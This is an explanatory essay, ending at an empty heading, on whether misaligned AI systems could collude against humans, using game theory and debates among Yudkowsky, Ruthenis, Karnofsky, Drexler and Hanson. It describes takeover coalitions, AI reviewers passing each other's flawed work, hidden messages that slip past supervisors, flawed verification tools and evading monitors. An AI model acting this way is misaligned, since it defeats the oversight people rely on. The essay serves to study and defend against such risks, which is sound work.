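# Whether AI systems could cooperate against human interests, and why it matters that states do not cooperate on AI

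## What cooperation requires, among AI systems and among states

AI safety researchers study whether AI systems could cooperate against the people they ought to serve, while AI governance researchers study whether rival states, especially the United States and China, can cooperate to limit AI's dangers. Both fields draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The two questions are also connected in practice, because a government that wants to restrain a group of AI systems may need its rivals to do the same. The AI systems may be better at cooperating than the governments are.

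An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, messages or other software. Its principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues use the terms in roughly this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, though they admit that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

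Copies are running instances of the same trained model. Because software is easy to duplicate, a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of copies. But copies do not necessarily pursue the same outcome. If two copies of a shopping assistant each try to buy the last concert ticket for a different user, their goals are alike but conflict, because only one user can get the ticket. Hammond and colleagues use "the same objective" only for agents that rank every outcome identically, like teammates who care only whether the team wins.

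Cooperation means acting together so that each party does better than it would alone. It can be good or bad for outsiders. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone whom the parties ought to serve or compete for. Firms that agree to keep prices high collude against their customers. If an AI agent checks another agent's work and approves it despite its faults so that both score well, it colludes against whoever asked for the check.

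### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents pursue and by whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. The report illustrates it with an experiment on making way for emergency vehicles. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Versions without this training failed to clear a path in two of 40 simulated scenes. The specialised pair failed in 31, although each model followed a sensible rule.

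Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any outcome among agents with differing objectives where another outcome would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. War, lawsuits and the ruin of a shared fishery all count. In a low-stakes case, everyone's AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and then nobody could get a table.

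Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete or to check each other. The report's definition covers any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, whether or not we can say they intended it. Human law often looks for secret communication between the parties. That test may work poorly for AI agents, since two agents can act together merely because the same process shaped both.

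Miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect this of conflict or collusion, where the agents' objectives differ from what people want and more capable agents may do more harm. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as an engineering problem that common standards can solve. It describes conflict and collusion as the direct consequence of agents maximising utility, and claims that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably" gravitate to them whatever their safety training. That seems too strong. Training helps determine what an agent pursues, so the conclusion follows only if training has failed to instil the right aims. Better communication channels between agents help prevent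 miscoordination and often conflict, but they also make collusion easier.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of why cooperation is hard is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Each of two players chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to cooperate or to defect. With commonly used numbers the payoffs are these, the first player's given first:

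| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in either case, so two players who each look after their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

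The players may be people, firms, states or AI agents. Read "cooperate" as slowing down and "defect" as pressing ahead, and the table describes a simple race, a contest in which each developer or state gains by being first and loses by slowing down alone. (Fuller models of AI races add risk and uncertainty, and do not always keep this structure.)

Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and each player gives a payoff in the next round a fraction δ of the weight of a payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead δ², and so on. δ can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose too that both players follow the rule game theorists call "grim", which is to cooperate until the other player defects once and then defect forever.

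A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice as long as

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the cheat's payoff today and the later payoff under punishment. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25, so the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. The threat is credible because once both players expect defection, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

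The threshold assumes that each player sees what the other did and that neither knows which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people mostly do not reason like this in long games. Even when both assumptions hold, a high δ only makes cooperation possible, because two players who always defect are also each giving the best reply to the other, however much the future matters.

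Experiments with AI agents fit that last caution. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and could react over time to what the others took. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. The agents had repeated chances to reward restraint and often did not, though these models are old and the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

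### Why rivals fight when a bargain would be cheaper

The worst defection among states is an attack, which may end the repeated game between them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the standard account in political science, starts from the puzzle of why rational leaders fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so leaders who foresee this should be able to agree on roughly what the war would have given them and avoid the destruction.

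Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 points. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole territory, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. War is then worth, on average, 60 − 10 = 50 points to A and 40 − 10 = 30 points to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50 points, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points than with war.

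This is the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, with the stakes set at 1, it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and the c's are the costs of war. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 20 points, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The proof assumes that neither leader likes risk for its own sake, that there is some true probability of victory, and that the parties can divide the stakes finely enough. We still need to explain how two sides can fail to reach a deal when this range exists.

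One obstacle is private information. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning a war at 60%, while B knows something about its own forces that A does not and puts its chance at 70%. If fighting would lose each side 10 of the 100 points they are dividing, A will hold out for 50 and B for 60, which is more than there is to share. B could tell A what it knows, but a weak B would say the same thing to get a better deal, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view just by announcing that it was wrong, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

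AI agents that negotiate for a buyer and a seller face the same problem on a small scale, since each does better by hiding the worst price it would accept. Hammond and colleagues stress that such failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable agents may still have them. They also suggest that AI agents may have a solution that states lack, because software can be inspected in ways that a general staff cannot. In the limiting case, programs could read each other's code before they agree.

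A commitment problem can arise even when both sides know everything. A bargain would benefit both, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise next year from 60% to 90%. B would then gain nothing by fighting (10 points of expected winnings, less 10 of cost), so A could demand practically the whole territory, year after year. A might sincerely promise restraint today, but nobody could hold it to the promise. B may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a 40% chance of a permanent victory. Fearon points out that the declining state in this model fears the peace it would later have to accept, not a later attack. He sees this motive among Germany's leaders in 1914, who were watching Russian power grow, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

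A large advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose each side still loses 10 points by fighting, but A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% if B does. A now needs at least 65 points to accept peace, and B will leave it at most 55. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but under any division at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because a party that has been destroyed cannot punish anyone in the next round. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. He expects first-strike advantages mostly to narrow the range of divisions that both sides would keep to, which makes the other problems worse.

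A state whose military, economic or research strength rests largely on advanced AI might gain power quickly and be unable to make a credible promise not to use it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that such commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to earn little trust by default, because a deployer can create an agent, run it from anywhere and delete it. Their report also notes that software might be able to make firmer commitments than people can, for instance by reliably erasing what it has learned in confidence. But the same ability would let an agent make threats it could not back out of. The report cites the Soviet Union's Perimeter system,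 which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated.

The third obstacle is a prize that the parties cannot divide. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, because a dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this obstacle the least convincing of the three, since rivals can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. A lead in AI could look indivisible to states, and sole control of a computer system could look indivisible to two AI agents. In both cases, one would have to ask why sharing access, taking turns or paying compensation would not work.

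*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, disputes how much his theory explains. It accepts his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares the outbreak of any particular war to a coin toss. On that view, the theory can identify dangerous situations but can't predict which of them will lead to war.

### Comparing the two kinds of party

These models apply whether the players are governments or programs, though the two meet the conditions for cooperation in different ways.

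Many AI agents are built on the same few models, and similar systems may predict one another more easily. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing its own copy might cooperate because it reasons that the copy will very probably make the same choice, giving them 3 points each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning. Others reply that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and that defecting still scores 1 or 2 points more whatever the copy does. Cooperation can also be harder if the copies serve different principals, or if developers monitor or cut the communication channels between them.

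States have to rely on verification, which means checking that another party does what it has agreed to do, but rivals have the most reason to hide much of what states would want to check. States also answer to people at home. Fearon deliberately leaves most domestic politics out of his model, but it appears often in his cases. In July 1914 the German chancellor concealed how firmly he backed Austria, partly to keep the support of the Social Democrats. This helped delay the British warning that might have made him more careful.

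AI systems can share training, be copied easily and communicate easily, while states face slow inspections and domestic opposition. Do these advantages let AI systems reach and keep agreements with each other before states can agree on how to restrain AI systems?

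## The view that capable AI systems would side with each other against humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expects sufficiently capable AI systems to reach such agreements and to leave humans out of them. He is arguing against a popular hope that many powerful systems with different goals would hold each other in check. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) finds this hope in *Gaming the Future*, a book from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute that uses the American constitution as its model. The essay also explains Yudkowsky's worry that the systems could bargain freely and check one another while people still faced something like a government with no checks on it.

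### Twenty systems smarter than us

Yudkowsky put the argument most briefly in a reply to Eric Drexler, an engineer who had proposed getting safe work out of many AI systems by keeping them from colluding. He imagines twenty systems, all much smarter than their designers, that would all do better by cooperating than by turning on each other. The designers have arranged incentives meant to make the systems turn on each other anyway. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect this to work, because the systems don't want what the designers want and are better than the designers at getting around obstacles. For example, he suggests that each system could model the range of systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return.

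On this view, AI systems could side with each other without having similar goals, as long as their goals are not exact opposites. Even two systems that each have plans for the whole universe can meet this condition, although one objector replied that they are in effect exact opposites because only one can have it. Suppose each system values its own control of the universe at 1 and everything else, including its rival's control and its own shutdown, at 0. If people would otherwise switch both systems off, getting rid of the people and tossing a coin for the universe is worth 0.5 to each system, compared with 0 for shutdown. The coin toss would be worthless only if each system valued its rival's control at −1, since ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and few goals would be like that.

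Yudkowsky argues that one of the systems would not ally with people against the other, because people cannot predict the systems well enough. A conditional promise ("I will cooperate if you would") is useful only to a party that can tell what the other would do, and he expects the systems to be able to predict each other in this way. He adds that people who did understand an AI system that well would not need twenty of them, because they could bargain with one or build one that they knew would cooperate.

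### Two colonial powers and a tribe

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis tried to make the same case without the exotic parts in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), which first reviews the usual ways superintelligences might combine. Better reasoners may come to reason alike, since there is a best thing to do for a given goal and situation. Each could then predict the others roughly as it would predict its own copy, and they could settle on a plan without communicating. Or they could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs, and give it all their resources. Both routes depend on disputed theory about how AI systems could bind themselves to a deal. They could also hide messages in ordinary work, using slightly odd phrasing or unusual programming habits that human supervisors would miss. People might ask another AI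 system to look for these messages, but it would have to read them, and the first one might contain a good argument for changing sides.

Ruthenis finds all of this plausible but doesn't think any of it is necessary. He thinks powerful parties who hate each other often combine against weaker ones simply because they talk to each other more. In his story, two rival industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in return for protection. The nations take the offers seriously, but they hold many meetings with each other between meetings with the tribe, and they use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip. Eventually both know about the scheme, and one nation makes the other a better offer than the tribe could. Ruthenis writes that the weaker parties in such cases "can't get to the negotiation table."

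A commenter objected that colonial powers constantly fought each other and that native peoples took sides. Which side they chose could matter a good deal; in the commenter's example, the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis replied by asking how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides. I think this history shows only that weaker groups can't rely on rivalry among stronger powers to protect them, and not that stronger powers reliably side with each other.

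The story also assumes that AI systems keep meeting. Another commenter described a system that handles one request at a time and then loses all memory of it. It might check the next five minutes of treatment for a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building. Such a system has no later meeting at which to bargain. Developers can build AI this way, but *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), written after a large group of OpenAI agents organised itself in July 2026, points out that they now also train agents to coordinate on coding projects too big for any one of them. The post argues that this training also gives agents the abilities they would need to collude, and that researchers should study the inclination to collude separately.

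### Numbers instead of superior intelligence

Yudkowsky and Ruthenis both have superintelligence in mind. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities would be enough to defeat humanity if there were very many of them and they worked together. His argument starts from the cost of computing.

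He imagines a system, arriving around 2036, that can do nearly any intellectual work a person could do from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of computing to run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Karnofsky turns this into "several hundred million copies for about a year each." That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers. The estimate depends on the ratio between the two costs, and both are guesses. If a copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be about 30 million of them, which is still more than ten times the personnel of the American armed forces.

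Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He compares the systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed uprisings until it sees a chance of winning. In the meantime they would behave well, and people would give them more work and more machines. They could look for machines that nobody would think to switch off, for instance by paying or threatening people to rent computers for them. He also considers the objection that power would balance because many companies and governments would have AI. He replies that if the systems are willing to coordinate against humans, it makes little difference who owns which, and "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

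Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would be willing to side with each other against humans. He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason," people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then works out what would happen. His essay gives no evidence that such a coalition would form, though it is good evidence that one would be dangerous.

### Copies with one goal and rivals with one enemy

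The reasons to cooperate differ between these cases. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AIs are copies of a single model, whereas Yudkowsky's twenty systems and Ruthenis's colonial powers have different goals.

Suppose a fault in training gives a model the goal of making as many paperclips exist as possible. Two copies of this model don't care which of them makes the paperclips, so neither gains anything by betraying the other. A copy might even accept its own deletion if that helped the rest. But if the fault gives each copy the goal of scoring highly on its own task, the copies are rivals whenever one can score at another's expense, like the two shopping assistants after the same concert ticket.

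AI systems that have only an adversary in common must also agree on how to divide what they take, and each must expect the others to respect that division once humans are gone. Critics of the view compare such systems to the Axis powers in the Second World War, who would probably have fought each other had they won. That may be right, but a quarrel after a takeover would come too late to help humans unless the systems foresaw it and refused to join in the first place. This would be a commitment problem of the kind that Fearon describes among states.

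There may also be fewer independent systems than developers. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answered a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who thought that people would have better defences against misaligned AI than a scenario of AI takeover allowed. In that exchange, the researcher Abram Demski replied that the best AI systems would build those defences and might all be on the same side. Even with hundreds of AI companies, he wrote, all of them would be training on similar data by similar methods, and a model whose training data includes another's output can come to act like it. This similarity makes it more likely that the systems can predict each other, though it doesn't by itself give them a shared goal.

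### What a joint seizure of control would have to pay

The full case needs four premises:

- the systems are misaligned;
- acting together pays each of them more than continuing to serve people;
- they can find and trust each other;
- people can neither outbid them nor stop them.

An example shows how much depends on each. Suppose two AI systems each get 5 points, by the standard of their own goals, from serving people. If they jointly try to seize control, they succeed with probability q and get 40 points each. If they fail, they get 0. Joining is worth 40q, so it pays when

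40q > 5, or q > 0.125.

Because the prize is so large, systems that care only about expected points would attempt a seizure even if it had only a one-in-seven chance of success.

Now let q be 0.5, so that the joint attempt is worth 20 points to each system, and suppose that a system which tries alone always fails. The payoffs are these, the first system's given first:

| | Other joins | Other serves |
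|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 20, 20 | 0, 5 |
| **Serve** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is easier for the systems than a prisoner's dilemma because neither gains by betraying a willing partner. Each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If a system thinks the other will join with probability t, joining is worth 20t and serving is worth 5, so joining is better when t exceeds 0.25. The systems therefore wouldn't need much trust, but they would need some. If each expected the other to serve, both would go on serving.

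People can make this collusion harder by rewarding a system that reports the other's plot. Suppose the report stops the seizure and the reward is more than 20 points. If its partner joins the plot, a system now does better by reporting it than by joining too. If its partner serves humans, the system still does better by serving them than by attempting a seizure alone. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which both systems end up with 5 points although they could have had 20 each. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences to escape this sort of dilemma.

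The system also has to believe that it will get the reward. If it thinks it has a one in two chance of getting the reward and counts a broken promise as 0, people must offer more than 40 points. If it thinks the chance is one in four, they must offer more than the 80 points the two systems would have shared after a successful seizure. A system could try to collect a large reward by inventing a plot, so people would need some way to check its claims.

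The more AI systems a plot against humans involves, the more of them could reveal it. If each of twenty systems would independently keep quiet with probability 0.95, the chance that none reveals the plot is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 0.99, it is about 82%. But independence is a strong assumption for systems with similar training, because they may all reveal the plot or all keep quiet.

This result depends heavily on the numbers 5 and 40, which come from the first two premises. If service were worth 30 points to each system, a seizure would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to be worth trying. Some of the systems might also care about people a little, even if training went partly wrong. One critic of Yudkowsky imagines two systems that both want to preserve humans, but one wants to abolish their pleasures and the other wants to increase them. The natural compromise is to preserve humans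 and leave their pleasures alone. The critic therefore expects the partly aligned systems to form their own coalition around their shared interest in human survival. This is a serious objection, because Ruthenis's argument assumes that none of the systems cares about people at all, and he conceded that he had not addressed the strongest case on the other side.

### Whether people could make a better offer

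In the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, Lukas Finnveden wrote that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, because if three systems would each get a third by winning together, one of them might do better by offering to defeat the other two with human help in return for, say, 80% of everything.

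Ruthenis answered that people could not be a party to such a deal. They would have no way to enforce it or to check that the system meant to keep it, so the system would turn on them when they were no longer useful. If people asked it for tools to verify its good faith, it would supply tools with hidden flaws. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't be enough, because the system could exploit a bug in the proof-checking software or a predictable human mistake about what the proof means.

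This seems right for a deal in which people hand over power now and rely on a promise later. It is less convincing for a deal that rewards an informer. If a system reveals a hidden back door in another system's code, people may be able to test the claim before rewarding the informer, and they need not give it any power over them. A defender of the view would then have to argue that the plotters would choose only plans too complicated for people to understand even with an informer's help. Very advanced systems might manage that, but they would have to give up many simpler plans.

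People also have an advantage as bargaining partners because they can make offers through contracts and courts, which they have other reasons to maintain. A system planning a takeover must rely on partners who are deceiving the people they work for. Revolutionaries have often turned on each other for similar reasons. The systems might avoid this problem if each kept enough power after the takeover to defend its share. Finnveden agreed that a takeover by all the systems together was not certain, but he thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large part of all future resources. Smaller offers might satisfy systems with modest wants but would have little effect on one that always wants more.

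*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes raising the value of service (the 5 in the example) instead of bidding against a particular plot. It argues that giving AI systems economic rights would allow many small trades between them and people over a long period, and that the gains from this trade would far exceed those from conflict. One reader asked whether sufficiently capable systems with property rights would soon own all the property. If they did, they might gain little from further trade with people, and the reason for peace would weaken just as they became most powerful.

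### A theorem or a forecast

Drexler objected to the logic of Yudkowsky's argument. He quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had said that worries about collusion led people to dismiss many otherwise promising ways of controlling AI. Drexler wrote that dismissing promising approaches requires something like a theorem, which general remarks about "smart entities" do not supply. He was claiming only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so describing other arrangements that would fail to resist it did not answer him.

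Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. He granted that almost any consistent kind of mind is possible in principle, so there must be some possible set of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, and some possible set that would cooperate with humanity. But he wanted to know which kinds people could produce with current training methods, whose results they can't read, before someone built a system that ended the world.

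I think Drexler is right about the logic. The argument shows that systems meeting its premises would have a motive to combine, but not that real systems will meet them, and one working counterexample would refute the claim that collusion is inevitable. Yudkowsky's reply turns the claim into a forecast, which is more sensible to defend but gives less reason to dismiss Drexler's approach without trying it. Still, people deciding what to build have to weigh probabilities, and a design that could resist collusion in principle is little use if nobody knows how to make it.

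The two also disagree less than it seems about AI systems that are only moderately capable. Yudkowsky said he could believe that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he doubted that this would help. He expected someone else to build stronger systems perhaps six months later, and he asked what the weak ones could do in that time to stop the stronger ones from destroying the world.

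## The view that AI systems can be kept from combining

Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be superb at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks, and that people could use them to build defences that would hold against stronger systems later. Because the defenders would move first, they could gather huge physical resources and limit what later systems could obtain, so a stronger system's plans would have little effect. One reader agreed that such systems could do the work but doubted that careful developers would find them in time, and guessed that this would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general-purpose AI.

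The plan also depends on getting honest answers from systems that nobody trusts, which means stopping them from deceiving people together.

### Choosing conditions in which plots fail

Drexler explained how to keep AI systems from combining in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He repeated the argument on an online forum in 2022 and, with comments dated 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely selfish superintelligence.

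Suppose people want a plan for protecting a power grid. Several AI systems propose plans, others look for faults in them, and people choose with advice from still others. A plan with a hidden flaw gets through only if every system that could spot the flaw keeps quiet about it. Drexler lists six things that affect how likely this is:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
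| **Number** | few systems have to take part | many have to take part |
| **Defectors** | the plot survives a defector | one defector ruins it |
| **Origin and aims** | the systems are alike | they have different histories and opposing aims |
| **Communication** | any system can reach any other | information flows through a few limited channels |
| **Repetition** | they meet often and see what the others did | each decides once and sees little |
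| **Knowledge** | they all know that these conditions hold | they don't know the situation they are in |

Repetition matters because, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of later punishment can hold a plot together. That threat has no force on a system that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards. (Copies that cooperate because they expect to reason alike don't need the threat.)

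Using more AI systems makes collusion harder only when a single defector can ruin the plot. One reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily find enough supporters in a large circle. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder among people too. Both can be right, because a coup needs only part of the circle, and a larger circle offers more recruits. But if twenty critics review a flawed plan, all twenty must let it through for it to succeed.

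Drexler thinks designers can choose the conditions that hinder collusion because they have ordinary reasons to want those conditions. Competing proposals give better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Using the same fixed model on successive problems gives stable results and also prevents the model from learning on one problem how to collude on the next. He compares the arrangement to a large organisation, in which different people draw up plans, choose between them, carry them out and check the budget.

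Drexler considers the suggestion that superintelligences could cooperate without communicating. He answers that each would also work out that it was surrounded by systems unlike itself, including judges and competitors, and would see that collusion was risky. His answer works only if the other systems really are different.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make it easier for AI systems to combine. Agents that work together on a large coding project need messages, memory and repeated contact. Drexler has shown that designers could avoid these things in a system that gives advice, but a company selling a team of AI programmers could not avoid them without giving up much of what its customers pay for.

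Yudkowsky also objected that AI systems looking for deception in each other would have to think about minds and deception, which he would rather keep out of an AI system's thoughts. He thought it would be safer, though still probably fatal, to build one system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that would go off if it started thinking about minds.

### How different the systems would have to be

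In the earlier example, twenty systems each had a 5% chance of revealing a plot. If they all decided independently, the plot had a 36% chance of staying secret. But if the twenty systems run on only four models, and systems on the same model always make the same choice, there are only four independent decisions. The chance of secrecy then rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and adding another hundred systems on the same four models wouldn't lower that chance.

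But if each model had a 50% chance of revealing the plot, perhaps because its developers had trained it to find faults, the chance that four models would all keep it secret would be only 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Drexler therefore needs only a few models whose failures are independent, though it isn't clear that a few companies training similar models on similar data can supply them.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the problem of monoculture in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. The paper cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. This result supports Drexler's list, though it doesn't show that the same measures would work on superintelligence.

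Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes count any number of copies as one source of information, but he says limits on communication can still stop copies from coordinating on a plan that needs new shared information. He also points out that people who hope to solve the problem with one trustworthy AI system are relying on a single source too, which seems riskier to him than anything he has proposed. One reader who found his case convincing still thought that a contest between just two systems would probably end in collusion as they became more capable.

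### Companies as police

In a different argument, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay said that companies will run most AI systems and will want those systems to serve them. The commenter expected companies to monitor their systems using other AI systems and interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what is happening inside a model. Each company can inspect its own systems, but the commenter saw no reason why rival companies' systems would be able to inspect each other's code or merge their goals, as they can in most stories about AI collusion.

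The commenter also thought that whatever helps AI systems trust each other would help people check them. If the systems plotted by email, for example, a person could pose as an AI system and ask about the plan. Anyone who claims that the systems would easily come to trust each other, while people couldn't find out what they want, therefore needs to explain the difference.

Karnofsky replied that this depends on powerful techniques for making an AI system do what a company intends, and that researchers disagree about whether such techniques will exist. The commenter denied relying on them and said the question was whether AI systems would be willing and able to coordinate. Another reader doubted that companies would let safety concerns delay a product that gave them an edge over competitors. A third expected a sufficiently capable system to outwit the interpretability tools. Someone replied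 that people would also use AI to improve those tools.

This argument is weaker for copies inside one company than for systems with different owners, because copies may predict each other well without inspecting anything. The agents that organised themselves in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI. The commenter did not conclude that the world would be safe. Companies and states could each control their AI systems well and still take the world somewhere most people don't want to go.

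### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that AI systems have no special reason to unite as a kind. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people tend to treat strangers as a single dangerous group, and that many fears about AI follow this pattern. One defender of his view points out that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they combined, but don't think of themselves as a side.

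Hanson expects what he calls "lawful capitalism," in which many organisations supply many AI systems and each system has rivals that are almost as good. He expects suppliers to test and monitor their products because testing is cheap and they have to pay for the damage their products do. He thinks the worst failures will look like military coups or managers stealing from a company's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. He would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance where outsiders could suffer more than the supplier.

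Hanson then asks why the strong so rarely rob the weak. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property, but they don't. He thinks kindness is only a small part of the explanation. Anyone who tried would face legal punishment. A first seizure of property is also hard to organise, and might make it easier for others to rob the thieves later.

His earlier post *Prefer Law To Values* applies this to a time when AI systems are far more capable than people. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to cares more about whether its people respect property than about what they value. In his view, people could live comfortably on their savings if robots keep the peace with them under the same law that robots use among themselves. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* he similarly advises that uploads, which are software copies of human minds, should live, work and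 trade under the same institutions as everyone else.

Fear of a second seizure can deter AI systems from the first, but the risk needed to deter them depends on how much people own. Suppose ten AI systems own 8 points of property each, and people own 20 in total. If the systems take everything from people and share it equally, each will have 10. If each then has a chance r of losing everything in the next seizure, it can expect to keep only 10(1 − r), which is less than its original 8 if r is above 0.2. If people own 120 points instead, each system will have 20 after the first seizure, and r must be above 0.6 to deter the systems. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest when people own little compared with the AI systems, which is also when people can do least to enforce the law.

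The critics focus on this weakness. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* notes that law protects the weak only as long as a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. That commitment may survive the arrival of AI systems if it comes from the way institutions work, but it may not if it comes from human empathy or conformism. A reply to another of Hanson's essays, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, makes a colonial comparison like Ruthenis's. It says the laws that kept the peace among European nations would not have protected a Native American people that relied on them.

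A place in a coalition is also of little use to people if it is temporary. The response to *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* considers an alliance of people and all but one of the AI systems against the remaining one. After winning, the allies would have to decide whom to turn on next. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes Hanson's retirement argument and suggests that AI systems might merge. If they did, they would not need courts to settle disputes among themselves, so people could not rely on such courts for protection.

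The peace Hanson expects also requires AI systems to have a stake in the law, since a system that can't own anything has no property to lose in a second seizure. He would leave capable AI systems free instead of enslaving them, and he expects this to cost little because easy copying would keep their wages near the cost of running them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the published version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under existing law, people and misaligned AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, with each side doing best by disempowering the other.

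A slower danger is that AI systems might use their positions to benefit themselves without any revolution. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson compares them to paid agents such as managers or lawyers, who can earn something extra when their employers can't see everything they do. He says economic research on such relationships doesn't support fears of a catastrophe. That is a fair challenge to people who predict one, but the research is about human agents, whom courts can punish and employers can replace.

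### What carries over from cartel law

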